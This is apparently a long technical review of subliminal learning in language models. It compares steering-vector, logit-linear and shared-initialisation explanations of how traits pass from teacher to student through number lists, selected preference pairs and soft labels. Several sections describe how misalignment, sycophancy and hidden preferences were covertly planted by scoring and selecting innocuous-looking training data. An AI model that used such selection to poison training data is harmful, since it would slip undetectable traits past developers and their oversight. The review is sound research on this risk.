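The algebra does not depend on what v means, so a student should learn a random vector as readily as one for cats. Blank and colleagues tested this with teachers steered by random vectors, by vectors for styles such as pirate speech and Shakespearean English, and by weak vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang. The weak vectors produced the intended style in less than 20% of the teacher's own answers.

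The students learned all of the vectors. Within 1,000 steps, the cosine between the student's shift and the teacher's vector was above 0.5 in every case, and the students became better than the base model at predicting the steered teacher's text. But a student's behaviour visibly changed only if the vector had a clear effect on the teacher's behaviour. Students whose teachers were steered with random vectors learned those vectors too, but questions about favourites or style would not reveal it.

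This suggests that the owl result is one case of a more common effect. Training on another copy's outputs may regularly pass on shifts in activations, but researchers notice only the shifts that match a trait they can name.

### Predicting which traits pass

If the student learns a vector, a trait should pass only if a vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals in Qwen, which fits this prediction. They found the same pattern in Llama and OLMo, where they counted only steering weak enough that the model rarely named the animal as its least favourite.

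Zhao and Zhong ran a harder test, which was whether steering could predict every answer that a teacher's data would strengthen. They worked with 30 traits at a time, such as 30 colours, and measured how much each teacher's data raised the student's probability of each of the 30 answers. They then added each teacher's vector to the untrained model and compared the resulting changes in probability with those from training. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 in twelve Qwen settings, and steering was the best or joint-best of six predictors in eleven of them. Part of this success may come from similarities between traits. A measure that used no steering, and only compared how two prompts shifted the number probabilities, reached correlations of 0.28 to 0.72.

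Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia-160M, the teacher's own probability of answering "dog" was a simpler and better predictor of transfer than the strength of the steering vector's effect. They fine-tuned 102 teachers to prefer dogs, using different training settings, and extracted a vector from each. The teacher's probability had a rank correlation of 0.859 with transfer, compared with 0.796 for the vector's effect. The teacher's probability alone explained 73.8% of the variance in the transfer ranks, and adding the vector's effect explained another 0.3 percentage points.

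Tang and colleagues compared teachers with the same trait, while Blank and colleagues compared different traits. A prompt that tells the model it loves raccoons presumably makes it name raccoons almost every time, so the strength of the teacher's preference may not explain why a preference for cats passes to the student and one for raccoons doesn't. Both measures were close to their maximum for about half of the dog teachers, which makes the two measures hard to separate.

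Still, the control exposes a weakness in the evidence from prediction. As with Zur and colleagues' number prompts, steering and training might succeed with the same animals just because it is easy to get Qwen to name them. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare animals that are equally easy to elicit by other means but differ in how well a vector elicits them.

### Teachers with a known vector

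Morgulis and Hewitt built their teachers with a steering vector instead of a prompt, so their experiment doesn't depend on whether a prompt acts like a vector. They froze a model and trained a vector until it made the model likely to answer with a chosen word or phrase, then added the vector at nearly every layer while the model wrote numbers. Across four models and nine animals, students of these teachers acquired stronger preferences than students of prompted teachers, who showed a clear effect only in Qwen.

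The student's activations shifted along the vector used to steer the teacher. When Morgulis and Hewitt steered the teacher only from a later layer onwards, the student's alignment with the vector also peaked at a later layer. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student's shift generally reversed.

The shift was also consistently strong when the student read questions such as "What is the capital of Bulgaria?". The account requires the student to apply what it learned from number lists to other text. A student that had learned a separate rule for number lists would not show the shift on such questions.

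Morgulis and Hewitt then tried to recover the vector from the data. They froze the base model again and trained a single new vector to predict the number lists. For animals, the new vector's average cosine similarity with the original ranged from 0.45 to 0.86, while the same procedure on ordinary number lists gave values near zero. The results varied more for phrases. In Qwen, the similarity was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" and 0.16 for a sentence about the end of the world.

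Number lists can therefore encode a vector in surprising detail. But these teachers had only a vector to pass on, so we can't tell from their students how much of a prompt's effect a vector captures.

### A direction in the output probabilities

Liu and colleagues start from prompted teachers and also find that most of the transfer runs along one direction. They call the accumulation along this direction during training "trait-direction drift". They derive the direction from the model's log-probabilities rather than its activations. They build a table with one row for each system prompt and one column for each reply, where each entry is the model's log-probability for that reply given that prompt. They then approximate each entry as the inner product of a low-dimensional vector for the prompt and another for the reply. The trait direction is the trait prompt's vector minus the average vector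 for neutral prompts.

Three dimensions capture at least 99.3% of the table's squared size, mostly because some replies are more likely than others under any prompt. After Liu and colleagues subtract each reply's neutral baseline, three dimensions capture 72.5–90.3%, so the prompts' effect is simple but not one-dimensional.

To test whether the direction matters, they added a penalty to the training loss whenever the student moved too far along it:

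| Trait in Qwen | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owl | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Whale | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Harmful answers | 29.5% | 6.4% |

The base model already names the dog 10.3% of the time, so the penalty removed most of the transfer for the dog too. Qwen's accuracy on the number task barely changed, while Llama's fell by about four percentage points in the animal experiments.

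This is good evidence that a student can fit the numbers without acquiring the trait, and that the trait depends on a measurable drift. It is weaker evidence that the student learns a steering vector, because Liu and colleagues measure the drift from the student's probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Many changes inside the network could alter those probabilities in the same way.

### Do students of prompted teachers copy a vector?

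Hadley and Gultepe present the main challenge to this account. They trained some students on numbers from prompted teachers and others on numbers from steered teachers. Both kinds of student acquired the teacher's favourite animal, and in Llama, students of prompted teachers named it almost 100% of the time. But only the students of steered teachers copied the animal's vector. Their activations shifted sharply along it at the layer where the researchers had steered the teacher, while students of prompted teachers showed no such peak at any layer.

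This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, whose students of prompted teachers did learn a matching vector. But the two papers don't compare the same vectors:

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Reference vector | Trait prompt minus neutral prompt, on number requests | "Tell me about" one animal, minus the average for 55 animals |
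| Where they measure the student's shift | At the end of the request | Across the number reply |
| Layers in the comparison | Average over all layers | Each layer separately, against a vector from layer 14 (Gemma) or 21 (Llama) |

Hadley and Gultepe's vector represents the state of a model that is about to talk about cats. Blank and colleagues' vector represents the state of a model that has read that it loves cats and is about to write numbers. These states may have little in common, and there is no reason to expect a student of a prompted teacher to copy the first. The student could have a cosine near zero with Hadley and Gultepe's vector and a high cosine with Blank and colleagues' vector, so the missing peak doesn't refute Blank and colleagues' account.

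Another of Hadley and Gultepe's experiments is harder to reconcile, because it doesn't use a reference vector. They froze the student's weights and trained a single vector on the number lists. The vector passed on the preference more strongly than a full adapter did when the lists came from steered teachers. It didn't reliably pass on the preference when the lists came from prompted teachers, although an adapter trained on the same lists did. Morgulis and Hewitt also report that they failed to find a vector using data from prompted teachers in preliminary experiments.

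The choice of layer may explain part of this. Hadley and Gultepe placed their vector fairly late in both models, whereas Schrodi and colleagues had found that training a single early layer is enough for transfer. But Morgulis and Hewitt's search began with all layers active, so a badly chosen layer can't explain their failure. (Prompted transfer itself worked in only one of their four models, which may have left little to recover.)

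The difference in models doesn't settle the question either. Blank and colleagues' experiment with paraphrased text used the same Llama model as Hadley and Gultepe, and adding or removing one vector had a large effect. But Blank and colleagues did not run that full set of tests on number lists in Llama.

Hadley and Gultepe suggest that a prompt is hard to compress. It changes the activations at every layer and gives later tokens something to attend to, whereas a steering vector makes one kind of change. The student imitates whatever the teacher's intervention did, so a steered teacher produces a student with a clean vector, while a prompted teacher produces a messier change. This explanation is compatible with Blank and colleagues' removal tests if the messier change has a large component along one direction, but not with the claim that one vector at one layer is enough in every model. Measuring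 Blank and colleagues' two vectors in Hadley and Gultepe's students would show how much real disagreement remains.

### The part that one vector leaves out

Blank and colleagues' own measurements also suggest that the student may learn something besides the vector. They added half of the teacher vector to Qwen in every layer, at the marker that opens the reply, and measured the loss on the cat teacher's numbers. This closed about 32% of the gap in loss between Qwen without a system prompt and Qwen with the cat prompt. Even if part of the other 68% has nothing to do with cats, a student has to learn more than this vector to fit the numbers well.

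Blank and colleagues list other limits besides the incomplete effects on behaviour. They studied mainly prompted teachers and had few data points. Gemma acquired traits much more weakly than Qwen, and the results in Qwen were less clear after ten passes through the data than after two. Blank and colleagues also have no principled explanation for why the choice of optimiser mattered. A single vector may approximate complex traits less well, because Dubiński and colleagues found that even a vector optimised for the task reproduced only part of a transferred letter-counting skill.

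## Fourth account: many weak correlations add up

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) look only at a model's output probabilities, not at changes inside the student such as a steering vector. They use the same kind of table as Liu and colleagues, and argue that the owl prompt makes almost any text slightly more or less likely. If a dataset contains many texts that the prompt makes slightly more likely, these small differences add up, and a student trained on those texts behaves as if it had the prompt.

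On this account, a teacher should be able to pass on a trait by picking the right examples from an existing dataset, without writing any data. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect the chosen examples to pass the trait to other models, which number lists mostly fail to do.

### The log-linear assumption

Let s be a system prompt, p a request and r a reply. The assumption is that

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

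where φ(s) is a vector that depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a vector that depends only on the request and reply. Both have the same number of entries, d, which Aden-Ali and colleagues put at roughly 10,000. The vector for an empty system prompt, φ(∅), describes the model's default state.

Liu and colleagues' table of log-probabilities can be extended to every possible system prompt, request and reply. If vectors with d entries reproduce the whole table, its rank is at most d. Researchers describe a model as having low logit rank if vectors with a fairly small d approximately reproduce the table.

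The limit on d is essential. Without it, every text could have its own dimension, and we could infer nothing about the model's answers on animals from a change in its probabilities for number lists. If there are far fewer dimensions than texts, number lists and sentences about owls have to share some dimensions.

The main evidence for low logit rank comes from *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025). The rows of their table were up to 10,000 passages of text, instead of system prompts, and the columns were up to 10,000 possible continuations. They measured the table's singular values, which show how much each successive dimension contributes. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ for most models and 0.536 for OLMo-7B.

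If α is above ½, a fixed number of dimensions can approximate the table to any chosen accuracy, however large the table grows, but if α is below ½, the number of dimensions needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. OLMo-1B had an α of 0.374 before training, so the structure isn't just a product of the architecture. The structure appeared early in pretraining. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes a similar experiment on OLMo2-1B with a different measure of error.

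But a fixed number of dimensions can still be enormous. If the power law held exactly, with an exponent of 0.536, in an unlimited table, 10,000 dimensions would capture only about half of the table's squared size, and capturing 90% would take over ten trillion. The prompts and replies in a particular experiment may need far fewer dimensions. Liu and colleagues, for example, needed only three to capture most of the effect of their prompts.

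### From the owl prompt to the owl answer

The owl prompt s changes the model's state by

v = φ(s) − φ(∅)

For any request and reply, the prompt therefore changes the log-probability by approximately v · ψ(p, r). We can call this number the text's lean towards owls. It is large for "I really love owls!" and close to zero for most other texts, but rarely exactly zero.

The derivation has four steps:

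1. The teacher writes its lists with the owl prompt, so on average they are more likely with the prompt than without it. This means that they lean towards owls on average.
2. The leans add up, so their total grows in proportion to the number of lists.
3. The student trains without a system prompt. Training raises the sum of its log-probabilities for the lists, which is approximately φ(∅) · Σψ(pᵢ, rᵢ). Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(∅) and leaves the text vectors ψ almost unchanged. The student's default state therefore moves towards v.
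4. The student uses the same default state when it answers a question about animals, so "owl" becomes more likely.

A model with two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose it can reply to a request with any one of four number lists, and the usual formula turns the inner products into probabilities. The default state is (0, 0), and the owl prompt changes it to (1, 0).

| List | Vector ψ | Probability without the owl prompt | Probability with it |
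| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.1, 0.3) | 25% | 27.5% |
| B | (0.1, −0.3) | 25% | 27.5% |
| C | (−0.1, 0.3) | 25% | 22.5% |
| D | (−0.1, −0.3) | 25% | 22.5% |

The first entry of each vector is the lean towards owls. The second entry is unrelated to owls and three times as large, so a single list mostly pulls the student in an irrelevant direction. But the teacher writes A or B 55% of the time and C or D 45% of the time, so the average vector of its lists is (0.01, 0).

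After ten lists, the expected total is (0.1, 0), but chance typically shifts the first entry by about 0.3 and the second by about 0.9, so the noise is larger than the signal. After 10,000 lists, the expected total is (100, 0), and chance typically shifts the entries by only about 10 and 30. With 1,000 times as many lists, the signal is 1,000 times larger but the noise is only about 30 times larger.

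Training on these lists moves the student's default state towards (1, 0), the only state that gives the four lists the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the vector for the answer "owl" is (2, 0) and the vector for "cat" is (0, 0). The two answers were equally likely before training, but at (1, 0) "owl" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "cat".

Moving the default state by v has much the same effect on the outputs as adding a steering vector. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and Blank and colleagues' account might describe how this move happens in a network.

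### Choosing the data instead of writing it

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested their account on preference data, which developers use to train assistants. Each example has a request and two replies, one marked as better. Students usually train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the student close to its original probabilities.

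If r⁺ is the preferred reply and r⁻ the rejected one, the score of a pair is

w = [log Pr(r⁺ | p, s) − log Pr(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the dataset's preferred reply when given the system prompt, and the second measures the same without the prompt. A high score means the prompt makes the model favour that reply more strongly. Under the log-linear assumption, the score is approximately the lean of r⁺ minus the lean of r⁻.

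The method, which the researchers call logit-linear selection, divides each score by the length of the replies, discards pairs with negative scores and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. The student then trains on the remaining pairs without the system prompt.

In the two-dimensional model, a pair with A preferred to C scores 0.2, and one with D preferred to B scores −0.2. Selection keeps the first and discards the second. Each pair it keeps leans towards owls by 0.2, whereas the teacher's lists lean by only 0.01 on average. Selection can therefore produce a much stronger signal per example than sampling from a teacher.

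The experiments used Tulu 2.5, a general-purpose preference dataset. Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describes the set-up. OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored the pairs, and the researchers kept the top tenth. They tried to plant three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | System prompt used for scoring | Restriction on the data | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
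| Love of an animal | Love the animal and bring it up in everything | No example mentions the animal | Mentions of the animal in answers to ten general questions |
| Foreign language | Reply only in a certain language | All examples are in English | Answers to ten general questions in that language |
| Misalignment | Be an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | No example relates directly to the prompt | Answers that a language model judges to be misaligned |

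The trained students showed all three kinds of behaviour without the prompt. For example, when asked to explain household budgeting, a student trained to express a love of elephants wrote that unexpected bills are an "elephant in the bushes" that can trample the whole plan.

Feng and colleagues repeated the selection with a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, the prompt "You really love owls." and four other preference datasets. They used only the first 20 tokens of each reply for scoring and training. Between 42% and 48% of the pairs in each dataset had a positive score, so pairs in ordinary data favour owls about as often as they disfavour them. The untrained model put owls in 0.5% of its stories. Whether students wrote about owls more often depended partly on the DPO penalty, and with a weak penalty they barely acquired the preference.

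Feng and colleagues' best evidence that leans add up comes from another experiment, in which the model answered the same questions with and without the owl prompt. They marked the answer written with the prompt as preferred. After they filtered out visible signs of owls, about 106,000 pairs remained. Students trained on 4,000 random pairs barely acquired the preference for owls, while those trained on the 4,000 highest-scoring pairs clearly acquired it, except at the highest adapter rank. The two datasets had the same origin and size and differed only in how strongly the pairs leaned toward the preference.

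Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on examples with one reply each than on preference pairs. Single-reply datasets are often less varied, and most of their examples also move the student towards whatever the dataset was designed to teach. In a preference pair, much of what the two replies share cancels out. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) does use a single-reply version of the score to pick 150 examples for each behaviour from a pool of 50,000.

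### How much the selection experiments prove

The experiments strongly support the idea that small effects of a prompt on unrelated text can add up to a visible behaviour. They also extend subliminal learning by showing that the data doesn't have to come from a model with the trait. People or models with no liking for owls could have written all of the selected data.

The experiments are weaker evidence for low logit rank. The score uses only ordinary log-probabilities and would be the same even if the table had no simple structure. The steering-vector account also predicts that a student will acquire the trait from data that the trait prompt makes more likely. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, leaves open whether low logit rank explains these effects.

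Shetty presents a theorem that connects selection more closely to the log-linear assumption. If a student comes close to minimising the DPO loss on the selected pairs, then under mild further conditions, training changes its preferences between the replies in the dataset in roughly the way the system prompt would have. More precisely, the correlation between the two sets of changes stays above some fixed level. This guarantee covers only the pairs in the dataset. Extending it to questions about animals requires the log-linear assumption to hold for those questions too.

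The theorem also requires the model that scores the pairs to be close to the student's starting model, so it doesn't cover students from other model families. The account predicts that the data should work on them too.

### Do texts lean the same way in every model?

Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that the text vectors ψ are roughly the same in all models, while each model has its own vectors φ for its default state and system prompts. Syla and Li (2026) explain in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by Shetty, that this similarity in text vectors is why selected data should work across models. A text that leans towards owls in OLMo should also do so in Llama.

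For selected preference pairs, the prediction holds fairly well. The conference abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the effect persists across models with different architectures. The Stanford slides list students other than OLMo2-7B for animals and misalignment, but for the foreign-language behaviour they list only OLMo2-7B as teacher and student.

An independent test supports the claim. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5 for sycophancy, and did the same for misalignment. They then trained OLMo itself and four other models, including Llama and Qwen models, on the selected pairs. This increased the targeted trait compared with both the original models and training on random pairs.

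Hu and colleagues also searched for a system prompt that would make each untrained student best fit the selected pairs. For the misalignment data, the search in Qwen produced a prompt about an entity "whose sole purpose is to spread misery and cause suffering". For nearly all the students, at least one search produced a prompt that revealed the trait, while searches on random pairs almost always produced generic prompts. So the pairs that OLMo selected also lean towards the trait under the other models' probabilities, as the account predicts.

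Number lists are a problem for this account. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama students on the same one million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen students named the cat in 57–80% of their answers, and the Llama students in only a few percent. The Llama model had never named it in 1,000 answers before training, so some of the preference passed to the Llama students. But the effect was far smaller than we would expect if the correlations between the lists and cats were equally strong in both models.

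Blank and colleagues' experiment with steering vectors supports the same conclusion. OLMo's steering vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists, but they should have made it better if number lists had the same text vectors in both models.

### Possible replies

The simplest reply is that models share text vectors for meaningful text but not for arbitrary numbers. Models are trained on similar human writing, so they should make largely similar predictions about which replies a flatterer or a tyrant would prefer. Nothing in that writing determines whether a love of cats makes 571 more likely than 572, so training could produce a different association in each model.

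Golowich and colleagues found some evidence that models share structure, but it isn't conclusive. Passages were related to one another in similar ways in different models, and within OLMo-1B, these relationships largely survived when they replaced the continuations with shuffled nonsense. But two models can have the same relationships between passages even if a number list leans one way in the first and the opposite way in the second. If we reversed the first entry of every number list in the two-dimensional example, the relationships between system prompts would not change, but training on lists from the original model's owl teacher would now make "owl" less likely.

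Another reply is that number lists have a weaker signal. If a typical text leans towards or away from a trait by a small amount δ, selection can keep the texts that lean by about +δ, but a teacher's samples lean towards the trait by only about δ² on average. In the two-dimensional model, these two leans are 0.1 and 0.01 for single lists. If two models only partly agree about the text vectors, the signal in selected pairs might still survive, while the much weaker signal in number lists might not.

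Weak correlations can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues took lists from a teacher built on a different model from the student's, and selected those that leaned most strongly towards owls according to the student's own probabilities. The preference still passed more weakly than it did when teacher and student shared a model.

Also, the selected pairs may contain hints of the trait. The researchers removed direct references, but a reply can be slightly flattering or domineering without any telltale word. If a student from another family learns from such hints, the transfer is closer to ordinary learning than to subliminal learning. This explanation seems quite plausible for sycophancy and misalignment, which affect the tone of many kinds of text. It is less obvious how a preference for elephants would leave hints in pairs that never mention them.

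These explanations are compatible, and each requires weakening the claim that all models share the same text vectors. The account explains transfer within one model without that claim, because the teacher and student start with the same vectors.

### What the account leaves out

The account divides a model into a default state, which fine-tuning changes, and text vectors, which stay fixed. In a real network, the same weights help determine both, so the student could memorise the number lists by changing their text vectors without changing its default state. Assuming that the text vectors stay fixed rules out this possibility without explaining why it doesn't usually happen in training.

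The account therefore can't explain why the training method matters so much. Feng and colleagues trained some students with rank-1 adapters and fully fine-tuned others. Both groups started from the same model and trained on the same lists, so the prompt direction, every text vector and the sum of the leans were the same for both. Yet only the students with adapters acquired the preference.

Hu and colleagues found a similar gap within single models. When they searched for the system prompt that best explained number lists from Llama teachers, they reliably found prompts that named the teacher's animal. But Llama students trained on the same lists with standard adapters hardly changed. The students did acquire the preference when the researchers trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the network's first activations, or added 16 extra tokens to their system prompt. The data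 was correlated with the trait, but the standard training method didn't move the student far enough towards it.

The derivation also treats training as a simple pull towards the sum of the text vectors. Optimisers can rescale each weight's gradient separately, which changes the direction of the step as well as its size. The account leaves this out, so it can't explain why the component along Blank and colleagues' teacher vector accumulated with some optimisers but not others.

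Finally, v exists only for behaviour that a system prompt can already produce in the model, which may be why Syla and Li describe these effects as drawing out latent tendencies. The account predicts which direction a dataset should push a student, but it would need to include the weights and how they change during training to predict how far the student will move.

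## Must teacher and student share a starting point?

The accounts lead to different predictions about a student built on a different model from its teacher. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that a number list is linked to owls in every model, so any student that trains on it should acquire some of the preference. Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector's side effects on digits are specific to one model, so the preference should mostly pass only to students built on the same model as the teacher.

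The theorem covers only students that share their teacher's starting weights, so it doesn't show whether a shared start is necessary. The common belief that it is necessary comes from early experiments in which traits failed to pass between models.

### What the failed transfers show

Cloud and colleagues found one exception among the OpenAI models, where preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. This is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training), so the result seemed to support the rule that teacher and student must share a starting point.

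Blank and colleagues later tested Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B in both directions. They trained each model on the other's number lists and collected 5,000 answers about favourite animals from every student:

| Teacher's animal | Qwen before training | Qwen after OLMo's lists | OLMo before training | OLMo after Qwen's lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
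| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

These results rule out a rate anywhere near the 68% that Qwen students of a cat-loving Qwen teacher reached, but they are weaker evidence against a small effect. Four of the six rates fell, so training on another model's numbers seems to change answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference. Because the students were compared with untrained models, such a fall could hide a small gain. Students of a neutral teacher from the other family would be a better comparison.

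Like GPT-4.1 and Qwen, these two models differ in so many ways that the failed transfer doesn't show which difference matters. There were already signs that the rule wasn't strict. Feng and colleagues' Llama students had picked up a little of a Qwen teacher's preference for cats, and Tang and colleagues point to a few modest cases of transfer between models through number lists in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*.

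### Digit classifiers with matching heads

Brockers and colleagues tested which parts of the starting weights matter in the handwritten-digit experiment. Their standard network has two hidden layers of 256 units each and ten extra outputs. They treat its output layer as two heads, both connected to the last hidden layer. The digit head computes the ten digit outputs, and the extra head computes the extra outputs. As before, the teacher trains only through the digit head and the student only through the extra head.

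Before training the student, the researchers gave some of its layers new random weights:

| Part of the student with new random weights | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Either hidden layer, or both | Weaker transfer, which recovers with enough extra outputs |
| Extra head | Very little transfer |
| Digit head | Chance accuracy with any number of extra outputs |

Under the best conditions, students with entirely new hidden layers classified 96.8% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for their teachers. These students had 500 extra outputs and trained on five million noise images. The researchers also froze the teacher's digit head and the student's extra head, so that training could not make the two networks' heads diverge.

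A small example shows why the heads matter. Suppose the last hidden layer has two activations, and the teacher's are (2, 0) for some image. If the rows of its extra head are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), its extra outputs are 2 and 1. A student with the same extra head can match those outputs only if its own activations are also (2, 0), whatever its earlier layers look like. If the student's rows are in the opposite order, its activations must be (0, 2) instead. A digit head that maps a large first activation to "1" and a large second one to "7" would then wrongly output "7" instead of "1", even though the student matches the teacher's extra outputs.

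A mismatched digit head is worse, because the student never trains it, so it can't correct it. Brockers and colleagues prove that students with a random digit head have an average accuracy of exactly 10%, however good their hidden layers are. A random head is equally likely to have its ten rows in any order, and for any image, a tenth of the orders put the highest-scoring row at the correct digit. Individual students can still exceed 20% by luck.

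Brockers and colleagues conclude that transfer has two conditions:

1. The student must learn the teacher's last-layer activations well enough that the match extends from noise to real digits.
2. The teacher's digit head after training must be compatible with the student's untrained one.

A student can learn the teacher's activations if it has nearly the same starting weights as the teacher or the same extra head. A student with the same starting weights but a random extra head can recover a little, because training moves its extra head back towards the teacher's. A student that shares neither the starting weights nor the extra head learns a randomly rotated version of the teacher's activations, which its digit head can't use.

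These conditions fit Chauhan and Shah's finding that replacing the student's whole output head did more damage than replacing only the weights for the extra outputs. Li and colleagues' failed students had different heads as well as different hidden layers, so their failure doesn't show that the hidden layers have to match.

The theorem about starting weights also relies on matching heads. Let K be the table of rates at which the last hidden activations change with the weights below them, let D be the teacher's change in those weights, and let A_T and A_S be the extra heads of the teacher and student. Leaving aside a noisy term from the heads' initial disagreement, the inner product of the student's first step with D is

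η (A_S K D) · (A_T K D)

This is η times a squared length when the heads are identical, so it can be negative only when they differ. Brockers and colleagues considered a student whose extra head differs from the teacher's by random noise r times as large as the original weights. They estimate that, for small r, the average cosine between the two networks' weight changes falls to at most 1/√(1 + r²) of its value without the noise. The estimate fitted the first hidden layer well, but the cosine fell faster than this in the second layer.

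### The limits of matching heads

When the hidden layers don't match, the student can learn only the information that the extra outputs carry. Ten extra outputs depend on at most ten of the 256 directions in the last hidden layer, and ten directions contain on average about 4% of the signal that separates the digits, so students with new hidden layers need many extra outputs. Tasks with more categories also need a stronger signal. On datasets that include handwritten letters, student accuracy fell faster than teacher accuracy as the number of categories grew.

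The student's architecture can differ from the teacher's. Transfer worked when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer, and when it was a convolutional network with about as many weights as the teacher. The convolutional student needed noise with some spatial structure, because independent random pixels barely activate such a network. But the student's capacity has to be similar to the teacher's. A student with a very narrow first layer couldn't reproduce the teacher's outputs, while one with a very wide first layer overfitted the noise images and mostly failed to generalise to digits.

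Identical starting weights don't guarantee success either. As Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer of both networks, the student's accuracy first rose and then collapsed. In very wide layers, noise in the gradients rotates the student's extra head away from the teacher's. Freezing the extra head slowed the decline considerably, but some decline remained even when both heads were frozen.

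Brockers and colleagues present their results as evidence that transfer depends on compatible heads and not on a shared initialisation. They are right that the hidden layers don't need to share an initialisation. But the heads are also part of the random initialisation, and the students with new hidden layers still received copies of the heads. The experiments therefore narrow down what has to be shared, but they don't show that a trait can pass between two unrelated networks.

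It is also unclear how this applies to language models, which have a single output head for all tokens. Brockers and colleagues suggest that that head's rows for number tokens might act as the extra head, and its rows for animal names as the digit head. Related models often arrange their tokens similarly, so their heads could be compatible without being copies. The researchers leave testing this to future work.

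### Language models that share part of their history

Tang and colleagues separated the effect of random initialisation from that of pretraining by using families of small models whose developers had varied one or both. Some versions of Pythia-160M start from the same random weights but see the pretraining text in a different order, while others differ in both the starting weights and the order. They also used versions of OLMo-1B with different random weights, different pretraining text or both.

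Three released versions of Pythia-160M did not match their developers' description, which said they had different random starting weights and the original data order. Tang and colleagues compared the earliest saved copies and found that the weights differed at step 0 but were identical to the original model's at step 1, so something had apparently reset them. Anyone who relied on the description would have mistaken transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between models with different ones. Tang and colleagues therefore pretrained two new versions that started from different weights.

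They also repeated the original model's pretraining with the same random weights, data order and nominal settings, but on eight processors instead of 32, which changes how rounding errors accumulate. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. So even repeating the same training procedure from the same random weights doesn't produce models equivalent for subliminal learning.

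For each pair of models, Tang and colleagues trained students on number lists, using many different settings, and measured the probability each student assigned to the teacher's favourite animal.

Transfer between models is often too weak or rare to show up clearly in an average, so the researchers counted the students that beat every control for the same pair of models and the same animal. The gains below are for those students only, in percentage points over the matched control:

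| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same random weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
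| Different random weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Different sizes or architectures** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row shows more transfer than expected by chance. Where Pythia models differed in both respects, 19% of students beat every control. When the researchers randomly reassigned the labels "student" and "control", that share was at most 2.2% in 95% of reshufflings. Transfer therefore doesn't require the same random weights, data order, pretraining text, size or architecture.

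The medians overstate typical transfer between models because they leave out the students that didn't beat every control. They also pool different animals. For dogs alone, the four Pythia medians are 49.0, 10.4, 3.3 and 5.6 points, so the pooled 0.8 is partly due to animals for which the trait transfers less easily. Sharing the whole trained model is still by far the largest advantage.

In Pythia, the random weights have some influence of their own. In matched comparisons for dogs, students that shared the teacher's random weights but not its data order gained about 7 points more on average than students that shared neither. Sharing only the data order made no detectable difference to the average gain. In OLMo, sharing the random weights gave no detectable advantage. However, the Pythia models saw the same text in a different order, while the OLMo models saw different text. Different text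 may erase more of the random weights' influence, but the models also differ in other ways.

In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often appeared after long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. Control students deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference, so the damage alone doesn't explain the result. Transfer was also detectable after much shorter training, and the OLMo students hardly deteriorated at all. But the size of the gains in Pythia may not reflect what would happen in practice, where developers would normally stop training before it damaged the model.

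A student that shares the teacher's base model usually picks up more of the teacher's preference, but longer training can reverse this. In Pythia, transfer between a teacher and student with the same base model peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data, while average transfer across different base models was still rising after 20. Tang and colleagues made 72 comparisons in Pythia that kept the number lists fixed and changed only the student's base model. In 70 of them, the student that shared the teacher's base model was ahead at every measured step. In the other two, a student with a different base model overtook it late in training. Both involved the same teacher, and students that shared its base model lost most of the preference after an early peak.

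### Soft labels pass between models more easily

Tang and colleagues found a very different pattern with soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for every token at each position. They fine-tuned teachers on invented documents that mention in passing how much people love bears. Each student then wrote continuations of ordinary text and was trained to match its teacher's soft labels. A filter excluded continuations that mentioned bears or other animals.

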